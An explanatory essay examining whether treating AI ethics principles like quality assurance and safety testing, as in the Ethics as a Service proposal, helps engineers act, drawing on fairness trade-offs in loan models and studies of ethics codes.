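# AI ethics as safety testing and quality assurance: does the comparison help engineers act?

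## What are AI ethics principles, and what do engineers mean by quality assurance and safety testing?

AI ethics principles are general statements of the values people should respect when they build or use artificial intelligence (AI). A typical set commits a company to treating people fairly, protecting their privacy and being open about how its systems reach decisions. Quality assurance and safety testing are older routines that come from engineering. Engineers use them to check that a product does what it should and to look for ways it could hurt someone. Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, suggested that ethics would seem more relatable to AI practitioners if it looked more like those routines. AI practitioners are the people who design, build, test or deploy AI systems, including data scientists, designers and product managers as well as engineers.

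### The principles

Organisations began publishing AI principles in large numbers in the second half of the 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country had issued one on its own. Haas and Gießler (2020) reported in *In the realm of paper tigers* that AlgorithmWatch's *AI Ethics Guidelines Global Inventory* (2020) listed more than 160 guidelines in April 2020, only ten of which had practical means of enforcement. The inventory had reached 173 when the non-profit stopped taking submissions in 2024. Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide AI ethics*, gathered 200 from 37 countries. Each team defined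 "AI guideline" differently, so any single figure for 2020 is rough.

AI ethics documents share much of their vocabulary, but no principle appears in all 84 that Jobin and colleagues read. Transparency appears in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, privacy in 47, and solidarity in six.

Several researchers have tried to condense the lists, and the best-known attempt has five principles. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) first published them, and *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) sets out how 47 principles from six prominent documents fit under the five. Four come from bioethics, the ethics of medicine and biological research. Beneficence means that AI should do good for people and the planet. Non-maleficence means that it should do no harm, which in the six documents mostly means protecting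 privacy, keeping systems secure and preventing misuse. Autonomy means that people keep the power to decide, including which decisions to hand to a machine and whether to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. Justice covers sharing the benefits of AI, avoiding discrimination and protecting arrangements such as social insurance. The fifth principle, explicability, means that people should be able to find out how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

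Floridi and Cowls found the overlap reassuring but cautioned that the six documents often use similar terms to mean different things. The Council of Europe (2020) was more critical. It reviewed 116 documents and found that they tended to agree on generic principles but to "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice". Engineers face that disagreement as soon as they have to build something.

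### What "be fair" leaves open

An engineer at a bank has a model that scores each loan applicant between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to repay, and has to pick a cut-off. Only applicants who score above it get a loan. Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt call this a threshold classifier in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*. A lower cut-off gives loans to more people who would repay, but also to more who would default. According to *Decision-centric fairness* (2025), teams often set the cut-off only after training the model, because they may not know their limits on money or staff any earlier. If the bank has published a principle that its AI must be fair, the engineer also has to work out which cut-off would satisfy it.

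One way to define fairness in lending is to require the same score from every applicant, but there are others. The guide to PAIR's *What-If Tool*, software from a Google research team for probing models, presents imaginary experts who argue for different rules. One would require a score of 0.6 from men and 0.3 from women, arguing that interruptions such as maternity leave make women look less creditworthy to the model than they are. Another wants the approved group to mirror the applicants, so that if 30% of applicants are women, 30% of the loans go to women. Google Research's *Equality of Opportunity in Machine Learning* (2016) uses a similar loan example to explain another definition, under which the same share of the people who would repay should get a loan whatever their race or gender.

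These readings lead to different cut-offs and cost lenders different amounts. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) compared them in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, using American credit scores with race as the sensitive attribute. Their benchmark was a lender who sets a separate cut-off for each racial group purely to maximise profit.

| Reading of "fair" | What the lender must do | Share of maximum profit kept |
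|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | Use one cut-off for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Approve the same share of those who would repay in every group | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Do that, and also approve the same share of those who would default | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approve the same share of each group as a whole | 69.8% |

The percentages depend on the data and on what a default costs the lender, but a spread of thirty points would matter to a bank. The engineer also can't settle the matter by buying a "fair" model and choosing the cut-off later, because the cut-off can determine whether two groups get equal results. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example in which a cut-off of 0.49 puts 60 out of 100 people in the positive class in each of two groups. With a cut-off of 0.55 on the same scores, the numbers are no longer equal.

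*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) examines another definition of fairness, under which approved applicants should be equally likely to repay, whatever their group. On credit-score data, a classifier built only for accuracy did not meet this standard: 91% of the white applicants it approved would repay, compared with 79% of the black applicants. Equalising this rate, along with the matching rate among refused applicants, reduced accuracy by about one and a half percentage points. An engineer could not have done this by choosing a cut-off score alone, because no cut-off for the white group would equalise the rates without a further rule.

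Measurement can show the trade-offs of each reading of fairness, but it cannot choose between them, because the choice depends on what the bank owes to whom. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) calls fairness and dignity essentially contested concepts, meaning that reasonable people disagree about what they require and will continue to do so. On this account, a published commitment to fairness hides the disagreement and leaves developers to translate the word "as they see fit". Morley and colleagues accept that this gap between principle and practice exists, but think it is a mistake to fault the principles for it. A country's constitution is not expected to regulate medical appliances directly, because more specific laws do that. They worry that AI ethics has too little of this more specific guidance.

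### Quality assurance in software

Software engineers are used to vague requests. A customer's request for a "fast" app is almost as vague as a bank's request for a fair model. Engineers usually respond by agreeing with the customer on a requirement that someone can check, such as that a search must finish in under a second, and then they keep checking it. Quality assurance is the planned, documented activity that gives people confidence that a product meets its requirements. Kästner (2025) describes the main techniques in the chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* of *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building products around machine-learned models.

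Testing is the most common form of quality assurance. An engineer runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A function that returns the next day's date, for instance, should return 29 February when given 28 February 2020, but 1 March when given 28 February 1900, because 1900 was not a leap year. Machine-learned models do not come with such a specification, so engineers test them in bulk, for example by requiring more than 90% accuracy on a set of examples with known answers. Engineers also rerun old tests after every change, to catch changes that break something that used to work. These reruns are called regression tests, and many teams automate them and automatically block any change that fails. A release gate stops the whole product from shipping until it has passed its agreed checks or a named person has signed it off.

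In code review, other developers read a change before it goes in, and many organisations require approval from at least two of them. The quick reviews most companies use are only moderately good at finding defects, but they also reveal weaknesses that tests tend to miss, such as poor documentation. Reviewers can also read material that can't be run, such as requirements. In an older and much slower form of review, several people go through a finished piece of work together. This finds more bugs than any other technique, but it is expensive, so it is mostly used for critical code. Kästner mentions fairness audits as another possible use. After release, engineers monitor the live system, try out changes on a fraction of users, and keep a way to undo them quickly.

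All of these techniques inspect the product. A manager can also inspect the process by checking whether the team writes down its requirements and gets them approved, tracks known defects, and looks for the cause of recurring faults. An organisation that runs quality assurance through standing policies, assigned roles, records and regular reviews has a quality management system. At the bank, inspecting the product would mean measuring approval rates by group before launch, while managing the process would mean making sure that somebody measures them every time and that the bank records which reading of fairness it chose and who chose it.

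Both kinds of check have limits. Testing can find defects but cannot show that there are none, because no one can try every input. A well-run process prevents some sloppy mistakes but does not guarantee good software. Engineers also do not always carry out quality assurance, even though they know what it is. *Quality Assurance Basics* notes that many developers dislike a heavy emphasis on process and associate it with bureaucracy, and that there are many reports of developers who wrote almost no tests or skimmed their reviews under deadline pressure.

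### Testing for safety

Safety testing means testing a product for ways it could cause harm, before and after release. In ordinary functional testing, engineers start with the specification and check whether the product meets it. A product that meets its specification may still cause harm, so engineers testing for safety start with a possible harm and work out how it could come about.

The chapter *Safety* in Kästner's book borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure rises makes the tank safer even if the walls stay thin. Accidents often happen when each part works as specified but the parts interact in a way nobody foresaw, or when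 people use the system in conditions it was not built for. The book's chapter *Responsible Engineering* reproduces a complaint from a wheelchair user whom a delivery robot had trapped in the road by blocking the dropped kerb. A test of whether the robot stops at kerbs would not have caught this problem, because someone had to think about who else needs the kerb.

Safety engineers work from hazards. A hazard is a condition of the system in which an accident can happen, such as a delivery robot travelling too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians. The engineers list the hazards, look for their causes, design ways to prevent each one or reduce its harm, and gather evidence that the design works. They usually rank hazards by how likely an accident is and how bad it would be, and rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are often enough. The evidence is either a record of safe behaviour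 in use or a record of a careful engineering process, and regulators may want both. For new medical devices that use machine learning, the US Food and Drug Administration asks for offline tests of the model, a clinical trial of the whole product and proof that the company followed sound engineering practice.

This work is close to ethics in two ways. First, safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so engineers cannot establish it by examining a model alone. A credit score, for example, harms nobody until a bank acts on it. Second, Kästner counts stress, financial loss and poverty among the harms that safety engineers should consider, along with injury and property damage. On that definition, wrongly refusing someone a loan is a safety problem.

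### Before, during and after

Morley and colleagues divide checks of either sort into three phases of a product's life. Validation checks that the team is building the right system. Verification checks that the team is building it in the right way. Evaluation checks that the system still works in the right way once people are using it, and whether it needs revising. At the bank, validation would include asking whether this kind of score should decide loans at all, and what fairness requires of it. Verification would confirm that the software applies the bank's chosen cut-offs and that approval rates come out as intended. Evaluation would repeat the measurement months later, when a different mix of people may be applying.

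This process would set a time for deciding what "fair" means, assign someone to decide, record the reasons, and add a test that fails if the system drifts from what the bank decided. It would not tell the engineer which meaning to choose. Whether running ethics this way would make it easier to act on depends on three questions: whether engineers recognise ethics as their kind of work, whether they do it, and whether the systems they build are better as a result. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

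## What exactly was proposed, and why should it work?

Before writing *Ethics as a service*, Morley and colleagues reviewed the available translational tools, which are checklists, toolkits, templates and methods for turning an ethical principle into a design step. They matched each tool to the five principles and to the stages of building an algorithm. They found that most were hard to use, and found little evidence that any made AI systems easier to govern. In the new paper, they asked what a company would have to build around such tools to make them work.

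### Too flexible or too strict

Morley and colleagues considered nearly all the tools either too flexible or too strict. A company can use a tool that is too flexible for ethics washing, which means displaying ethical commitment without changing what it builds or sells. For example, if a toolkit offers a bank a dozen measures of fairness, the bank can pick one that its loan model already satisfies. A tool that is too strict might impose a single measure on everyone, even though people disagree about what fairness requires and a hospital may need a different measure from a school.

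Another weakness was that many tools could diagnose a problem, such as a biased dataset, but gave little help with fixing it. Nobody had properly tested the tools themselves, even though they set standards for AI systems. Practitioners also tended to treat them as a one-off compliance test to pass and then forget. A company could therefore write ethics into its business case and lose it from the code before launch, while having passed the test gave everyone a false sense of security.

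### What the company would commit to

Under Ethics as a Service, a company makes three commitments. First, it justifies all its design decisions by a common set of principles. It settles these principles together with the people its products are likely to affect, and reviews them regularly, perhaps once a year. Second, it follows the same procedure each time it turns a principle into technical standards that suit a particular system. Third, it arranges oversight during validation, verification and evaluation, so that someone checks the plan, the build and the system in use.

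A bank that made these commitments would take the same steps for its loan model and its fraud detector, but might end up with a different fairness standard for each. Morley and colleagues compare this to privacy engineering, where engineers work systematically towards an acceptable level of privacy but don't assume that every system will reach it in the same way.

The company could still abuse this process if its own practitioners ran all of it. Outside auditors are one remedy, but they often arrive after launch and have access to only parts of a system. Relying on them can also leave employees less able to make ethical choices. Internal auditors have better access but may have a conflict of interest. Morley and colleagues therefore split the work. They borrowed the idea from a type of cloud computing in which a provider runs the servers and storage and customers build their own software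 on top.

| Task | Company runs everything | Ethics as a Service | Outsider runs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code of principles | Company | Outside board | Outsider |
| Decide what each principle means for this system | Company | Company, using the board's process | Outsider |
| Choose the tools | Company | Company, from the board's approved list | Outsider |
| Review the product at the three stages | Company | Company | Outsider |
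| Audit the results | Company | Outside board | Outsider |

The board's members would come from several disciplines. None would work for the company, but they would see its documents, data and code. They would audit the company's whole conduct as well as the finished product, and their process would have to include a way to shut down a system that breached the principles. The practitioners would publish a record of who made each decision, when and why. The board would tell the bank how to choose between equal opportunity and demographic parity but leave the choice to the bank. It would later check whether the bank had followed that process and whether the result was justifiable.

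Such audits take money and staff time, so the paper suggests matching the amount of oversight to the risk. It describes a partial pilot at Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that works with AI start-ups. The start-ups began with the five principles, moved on to seven plainer instructions such as "use data responsibly", discussed a set of questions under each, and finished with practical tools such as software for finding bias in data. Members of an ethics board advised them. Three of the paper's six authors worked at Digital Catapult, and a fourth, Luciano Floridi, chaired its ethics board. The paper reports no results from the pilot and states that whether the idea works in practice "is yet to be seen".

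### What the paper predicts

Morley and colleagues compare AI ethics with safety testing only in their conclusion. They write that moving from principles towards procedural regularity will at the very least make the subject "seem more relatable to AI practitioners". They add that a procedural approach can help clarify the parallels with "other quality assurance processes, such as safety testing", and so make it more obvious why each design decision deserves careful thought.

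This is a prediction, and the paper offers no survey or experiment to support it. It is also modest, because ethics could seem more relatable without anyone doing more of it. Although the focus moves away from principles, the company still has to justify its decisions by agreed principles, and the board still writes a code of them.

Each of the three questions about engineers and their systems corresponds to a separate claim for the comparison, and each claim needs its own evidence:

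- **Familiarity:** engineers recognise ethics as their kind of work. Researchers could test this by asking them.
- **Use:** engineers carry out the procedures on real projects, including when a deadline is close. Project records could show whether they do.
- **Effect:** the systems they build treat people better. To show this, someone would have to compare systems built with and without the procedures.

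An engineer at the bank might see a check on approval rates as just another regression test, but a manager might still drop it to meet the launch date. The team might also run the check on every release but measure the wrong thing. A procedure doesn't strictly have to be familiar to engineers to have an effect, since a regulator could force the bank to change its cut-offs through one that its engineers found very unfamiliar.

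Morley and colleagues firmly claim only that engineers already know safety testing and quality assurance. They give a reason to expect that engineers will use the approach, which is that those who see the parallel will see why the work matters. The same group later surveyed practitioners. They hope the approach will be effective because medical and research ethics combine law, policy and set procedures with discussion of particular cases, and they think it reasonable to suppose that AI ethics would benefit from a similar mixture. But they expect that nobody will know whether the approach has changed a system's impact on society until after the system is released, because AI systems interact with people and with other systems in unexpected ways.

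*Crossing the principle-practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* (2024) presents a later version of Ethics as a Service for Brazil, with questionnaires, recommendations and an ethics board that evaluates the systems developers submit. It gives a different reason for calling the idea relatable, which is that modern companies already pay third parties for services that would cost too much to run themselves. That might persuade a manager with a budget, but it doesn't give an engineer a reason to see ethics as engineering.

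### Procedural regularity, from programs to companies

The term "procedural regularity" comes from law and computer science, where it had a narrower meaning. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) used it in *Accountable Algorithms* to mean that an automated system makes every decision under announced rules and applies them consistently. They took the idea from American due process, which requires rules to be general and not target a particular person.

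The main example is the Diversity Visa Lottery, through which the US State Department offers 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from underrepresented countries. The software puts the applicants from each country in random order and selects people from the top of each list. Some applicants suspect that the government favours its friends, and winners can face reprisals at home from people who think the visas were a reward for collaborating with the United States. In 2012, programming errors and lax management led the department to announce incorrect lottery results.

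Publishing the software would not settle these suspicions. The program gets its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so anyone who ran it again would get a different list. An official could therefore run the draw repeatedly until a favoured person won, and nobody could tell from the code. Publishing the applicants' details would invade their privacy.

Kroll and colleagues propose a redesign:

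1. Well before the draw, the department publishes a cryptographic commitment to its software. This works like a sealed envelope, hiding the contents but making it possible to prove later that nobody has changed them. The department makes another commitment to the applicants' data.
2. The software takes all its randomness from a single starting number, called a seed. The seed comes from sources that the department cannot control, such as a public draw, so the same seed and data always produce the same winners.
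3. The department publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that the sealed software and sealed data produce the announced result. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the software or the data.

If a dispute arises, a court can open the envelopes and repeat the draw.

Morley and colleagues cite this work but use "procedural regularity" to mean that a company applies its principles and tools in the same way each time it develops a system. A bank could satisfy either meaning without the other. It could apply one announced cut-off to every applicant without ever holding an ethics review, or it could hold a thorough review of every model and then let branch managers overrule the scores for their friends.

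The wider meaning is also harder to verify. Anyone with the right inputs can repeat the visa lottery and should get the same winners. An auditor can't rerun a meeting about what fairness requires, so they have to rely on the company's records and judge whether the discussion was serious. Morley and colleagues deliberately allow the same steps to lead to different standards in different settings, so a different result would not show that the company had broken its procedure.

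Kroll (2018) later moved in a similar direction in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, arguing that people who want to understand a system should examine how its makers designed it, including who set the requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Testing can show that software matches its specification, but Kroll also wanted people to ask whether the specification was right. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) kept the company-wide meaning in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, arguing that structured audits of these systems could contribute to good governance by promoting procedural regularity and transparency.

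In either sense, a regular procedure can produce bad results. For example, a lender could apply a discriminatory rule with perfect consistency. Kroll and colleagues say that consistent rules need not be good policy, but they value regularity partly because it makes further questions possible. If nobody can establish which rule a lender used, there is little point in asking whether the rule was fair.

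### Who has to accept the reasons

Morley and colleagues pair procedural regularity with public reason, an idea from political philosophy, to keep companies from repeating a self-serving procedure. Public reason roughly means that people who make rules for others should justify them by principles that all reasonable people could accept, whatever their religion or other contested beliefs. For example, a bank might justify refusing a loan applicant by saying that it treats everyone with the same repayment record alike, but not by saying that its developers trust the model.

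This is a demanding standard for engineering decisions. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) points out that John Rawls, the philosopher most closely associated with public reason, meant it for fundamental questions, such as constitutional essentials. Reasons that no reasonable person would reject are much harder to find for detailed matters, and reasonable people can disagree about any choice in how to design or use a system, such as the bank's cut-off. Morley and colleagues seem to accept a lower standard in practice, since they say that setting out trade-offs openly can lead to decisions that are imperfect but "at least publicly defensible".

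The paper's other philosophical source is discourse ethics, the theory of German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*, he held that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Anyone may join the discussion, question any claim and express their own needs, and nobody may coerce anyone else. Habermas wanted real people to hold this discussion, because one person imagining what others would accept might get it wrong. This is why Morley and colleagues want the board to treat affected people as "real interlocutors" who can change the design. They also use discourse ethics to distance their proposal from large technology companies' offers to audit their customers' AI for ethical integrity.

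In practice, no discussion can include everyone a norm affects. Habermas allowed participants to speak for people who are absent, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an objection: once two people can stand in for everybody, their conversation differs little from one person's careful thought. A bank with a million potential applicants would face this problem immediately. Digital Catapult's framework is one compromise. Its designers consulted affected people when interpreting the principles, but the start-ups received the questions meant to put discourse ethics into practice.

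### Reflection or a pass mark

A safety test normally ends in a pass or a fail. Morley and colleagues instead describe ethics as a reflective process that helps practitioners notice their own biases, and they do not want people to treat it as a goal that a company can objectively reach or measure. They also argue that a model can be fairer than an earlier version, but that it makes no sense to call it fair in absolute terms, just as one object can move faster than another without being fast in absolute terms.

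This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to safety testing, and with the board's power to shut down a system that breaches the principles, because both need a line between acceptable and unacceptable. The speed example suggests how to draw one. No speed is fast in absolute terms, but a town can set a limit of 30 miles an hour. A bank could likewise set a limit on the gap in approval rates between groups, record its reasons and block any model that exceeded the limit. Practitioners would reflect when they set the limit and when they revised it.

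Engineers might run the tests without reflecting on the ethics. Kroll warns that agile development, a common way of building software in short, repeated cycles, gives teams an incentive not to think deeply about the consequences of their requirements. Teams get quick feedback on whether the product works and fits the market, but they can miss questioning its goals. If ethics becomes familiar by joining that routine, teams may not think deeply about it either. Engineers would also have few ready-made tests to use. *Ethics Testing* (2026) observes that traditional measures of software quality leave ethics out, and that the closest existing method is fairness testing, which measures whether a system treats or serves groups differently.

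### Winfield's factory

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, separately compared ethics to quality in a conference talk in May 2021. His model was total quality management, which makes everyone in an organisation responsible for quality and for continually improving it. In *Ethics is the new Quality*, Winfield (2021) recalled working in a dirty, chaotic British machine shop in the early 1970s, where someone seemed to suffer a minor injury every day. British cars were known for poor workmanship at the time, while Japanese cars were reliable. British manufacturers learned, often the hard way, that appointing a quality inspector did not solve the problem. Under total quality management, assembly workers and cleaners could suggest improvements, and managers took their ideas as seriously as anyone else's.

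Winfield drew a parallel with five "pillars" of ethical governance that he had published with Marina Jirotka in 2018: an organisation should have an ethical code, train everyone in ethics, practise responsible innovation, publish transparency reports and really believe in ethics. An ethics board or an ethics officer can help but is not enough, because "Quality cannot be 'inspected in', and nor can ethics."

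That warning matters for anyone who takes "safety testing" to mean a final check before release. Morley and colleagues try to avoid this by giving practitioners much of the work and spreading it over three stages, and they say their approach covers all five of Winfield and Jirotka's pillars. The claim is easiest to accept for codes and published records, but it is hard to see how a procedure could make anyone believe in ethics, which Winfield calls perhaps the hardest pillar.

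Winfield's history also suggests a different reason why people adopt a procedure. In a footnote to the talk, Winfield says that competition forced manufacturers to adopt total quality management, that the biggest AI companies face no such pressure, and that regulation is therefore "both necessary and inevitable". Drivers notice when a car keeps breaking down and can buy another make next time, but someone refused a loan by a model may never learn that the decision was unfair. Winfield's account is one engineer's recollection rather than a study of British industry. If it is right, factories changed because they were losing customers, and making ethics feel familiar to engineers would not by itself give their employers a comparable reason to act.

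## Do principles change what engineers do?

Companies would have less need of the procedures that Morley and colleagues propose if principles alone changed engineers' decisions. The closest evidence on whether they do comes from studies of codes of ethics, which are sets of principles written for a profession's members or a company's staff.

### An experiment with software developers

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves that purpose in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

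Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text in another tab. The rest read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards.

Everyone then read 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of dilemmas, and chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each. In one, a developer could either download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home or stay late at the office. Seven vignettes came from dilemmas that developers had posted on a forum. The other four came from Cleek and Leonard's 1998 experiment on business students, which had also found that a code made no significant difference. McNamara and colleagues favoured dilemmas that had divided people in a pilot, because people don't need a code to make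 an obvious choice.

The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any vignette, for students or professionals. The result was the same when the researchers counted only students in the code group who had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the company's page. When the team's university, NC State (2018), announced the result, it quoted Murphy-Hill as saying that keeping the code up to date was still "an admirable thing" for the ACM to do.

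The study was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those without it. Even that gap was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many vignettes. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed moral reminder with a vague one. Both groups may have benefited, since the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, concludes in an evidence review that moral reminders help to prevent unethical behaviour.

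The study also measured what people said they would do. At work, an engineer has to notice that a decision raises an ethical question before any code can help, but participants didn't have to do this because the vignettes presented the question to them. A single reading also can't show what happens when a company trains people in a code for years, discusses it in meetings or dismisses those who break it. The result does count against the idea that engineers will decide differently just because someone has sent them a document. One possible reason is that codes often lack guidance people can act on, a problem that *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, also mentions.

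Knowing about a scandal may have mattered more than having the code of ethics. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software kept a car's emissions within the legal limit only when it detected an official test. Nineteen students mentioned the case afterwards, and none of them had agreed to write such software. The response counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students and 42 of the 105 professionals had agreed, including 21 professionals with the code of ethics and 21 without it. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers connect their decisions with well-known cases. But the study did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

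### Codes in other workplaces

Researchers had already been studying company codes for decades, with conflicting results. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviews 79 empirical studies. Of these, 35% found codes effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

The studies often measured different outcomes, such as whether a code reduced fraud or improved the company's reputation, and 61% relied on people's impressions of what happened at work. Only five were laboratory experiments. In one, Hegarty and Sims (1979) had 165 business students decide whether to pay kickbacks in a simulated marketing job. Students who received a letter from the company president supporting ethical behaviour behaved more ethically than those whose letter did not mention ethics. Unlike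 the ACM experiment, this one had a comparison group with no reminder, which may partly explain why it found an effect.

Mittelstadt cites the ACM experiment and three works on codes outside computing as evidence that codes do little. One of the three, a 1996 study by McCabe and colleagues, is a poor fit, since Kaptein and Schwartz, like McNamara and colleagues, list it among the studies that found a benefit. Mittelstadt's better evidence is *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (2010), a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño that pooled results from more than thirty years of research into unethical decisions at work. According to the CIPD's summary, merely having a code did very little to discourage unethical behaviour, but enforcing one had a moderate effect.

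That distinction is plausible, but although the meta-analysis is large, its conclusion about enforcement rests on a limited number of studies, as *Good apples in good barrels*, a later study of code enforcement, points out. Another meta-analysis, the University of Maryland dissertation *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, found that codes had a significant positive effect, as did enforcement and support from top managers. Kaptein (2009), in *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, proposed that a code's impact depends on five things besides its existence, including what it contains and how often the company communicates about it. How a company enforces its code probably matters too. The CIPD cites two randomised trials in which sanctions worked less well when leaders justified them as a deterrent, perhaps because people felt distrusted.

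Workplace rules do seem to make people aware of AI ethics. Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics in the Age of AI*, surveyed 100 AI practitioners and found that most were reasonably familiar with the idea, mainly because of rules and policies at work. This is evidence only that practitioners are familiar with AI ethics, not that they act on it. In the ACM experiment, nearly all the professionals thought ethics was important for success, but many still agreed to write the cheating software.

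### Four things medicine has

Many AI principles come from medical ethics, where principles have worked better. Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that they would work less well in AI development because the field lacks four things that help doctors act on them. A procedure could supply some of these.

| What medicine has | What Mittelstadt finds in AI development | Would a procedure supply it? |
|---|---|---|
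| A shared aim, the patient's health, and a duty to put the patient's interests first | Companies owe their main duty to shareholders | No |
| A long history of working out what a good doctor does | Developers come from many fields, and their professional codes are short and theoretical | Partly, over many years |
| Proven methods for turning principles into practice | Researchers have mostly tried such methods in universities | Yes, if it proved to work |
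| Licences, medical boards and malpractice law | A professional body can expel members, but they can carry on working | It would supply records but no penalties |

Methods are the comparison's most obvious contribution. But many methods for bringing values into design already consist of procedures, and Mittelstadt complains that they bring people and ethical questions into a project without showing how far the finished product reflects the values. A test of a bank's approval rates would help because it measures the product. However, Mittelstadt also warns against simplifying a hard ethical question until a computer can handle it, and a test can oversimplify a question in this way.

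A procedure could also help AI developers build up a history of past decisions and their effects. Doctors can often see what their decisions do to patients, but developers may never learn how their system affected people unless they check after release. If companies published the reasons for their past decisions, as Ethics as a Service requires, other developers could use them as precedents, much as doctors use earlier cases.

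Accountability requires someone with the power to punish. A record of who chose the bank's cut-off makes it easier to establish responsibility, but it doesn't give anyone the power to take away a licence. The outside board in Ethics as a Service could have a system shut down, but only because the company had agreed to this.

No amount of procedure would oblige the bank to put a loan applicant's interests above its own. Mittelstadt accepts that hospitals also face commercial pressure, but argues that strict regulation limits how they can respond to it. The paper's remedies therefore go beyond better methods to include licensing the developers of high-risk systems and holding businesses, as well as individual developers, to ethical standards.

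### Munn's charge that principles are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes further and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because companies can define their terms to suit themselves, as when the oil and gas industry promotes its use of AI in the name of sustainability. They are isolated because the industry and education system around them largely ignore ethics, so a code for one product doesn't change the surrounding culture. To show that they are toothless, Munn cites a council Google announced in 2019, which would have reviewed projects against the company's AI principles but could not have vetoed any.

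Munn also considers principles dangerous because they take money and expertise away from work that would do more good. This assumes that the two compete for the same resources, and Munn does not estimate how much either receives. Munn overstates the result of the ACM experiment, concluding from it that developers did not change how they worked. The researchers collected answers to a questionnaire and did not observe anyone at work.

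One of Munn's two alternatives is to confront the wider injustices that AI reproduces, partly by working with the people it harms. The other is narrower and consists largely of procedures: documenting where a dataset came from, reporting how well a model works for different groups, and auditing a system at each stage of development. Munn wants these procedures enforced, including through lawsuits and fines.

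These procedures still need principles. Testing a face-recognition model on people with different skin tones makes sense only if we accept the fairness principle that its errors should not fall mainly on one group. One audit framework that Munn recommends has developers check their work against their organisation's own principles. Munn doubts that anyone can translate contested values into technical rules, and mentions Ethics as a Service as one attempt to do so. If the doubt is justified, it also applies to the audits.

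### What principles are for

Morley and colleagues compare principles to a constitution. On this view, principles have the more modest role of setting limits on more specific rules. If a bank has committed to fairness, for instance, people can cite that commitment to argue that a test measures the wrong thing or that its threshold is too lax. Without some such commitment, the bank could say only whether the model had passed.

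Some of the vagueness Munn objects to is unavoidable because reasonable measures of fairness conflict. A guideline can still require the company to choose a measure and tell the people affected which one it chose. This would make a self-serving choice easier to spot, though it would not prevent one.

Principles also apply to cases that nobody planned for. Suppose the bank tests its loan model carefully, then adds a chatbot that discourages some customers from applying. Those customers never enter the approval figures, so the model still passes. An engineer who remembers why the bank runs the test has a reason to look at the chatbot too.

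People's principles can affect how well they follow a procedure. Two doctors may use the same consent form. One believes patients should decide for themselves and explains the treatment until the patient understands it. The other thinks doctors know best and just collects the signature. An audit of the paperwork might find no difference between them.

The history of medicine suggests that a profession's principles can change. As Mittelstadt recounts, the American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, took a paternalistic view of patients, and respect for their autonomy grew later. After abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left black men with syphilis untreated, the United States passed a research law in 1974, and the Belmont Report set out ethical principles in 1978. Mittelstadt credits principles with giving medicine a common language for identifying bad practice.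 But regulation and training also changed, so it is hard to say how much the principles achieved by themselves. Doctors rarely appeal to the principles directly in clinical decisions, and instead work within hospital policies that take them into account.

Outsiders can use principles too. If a bank has promised fairness and a journalist finds that it rejects one group far more often, the journalist can ask it to justify the gap. If the bank had promised only to follow a procedure, it could reply that it did. However, public criticism is a weak form of enforcement compared with the courts that usually enforce a constitution. Mittelstadt notes that the threat to a company's reputation lasts only as long as the public is paying attention.

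### From principles to procedures

Weak evidence that principles change what engineers do is only slight evidence about whether procedures would. McNamara and colleagues did not give any group a checklist, a review meeting or a test to run, so their experiment can't show that one would have changed the answers. Procedures might fail for the same reason codes do. Mittelstadt reports that people often follow the letter of a code rather than its spirit, treating it as a checklist instead of thinking critically.

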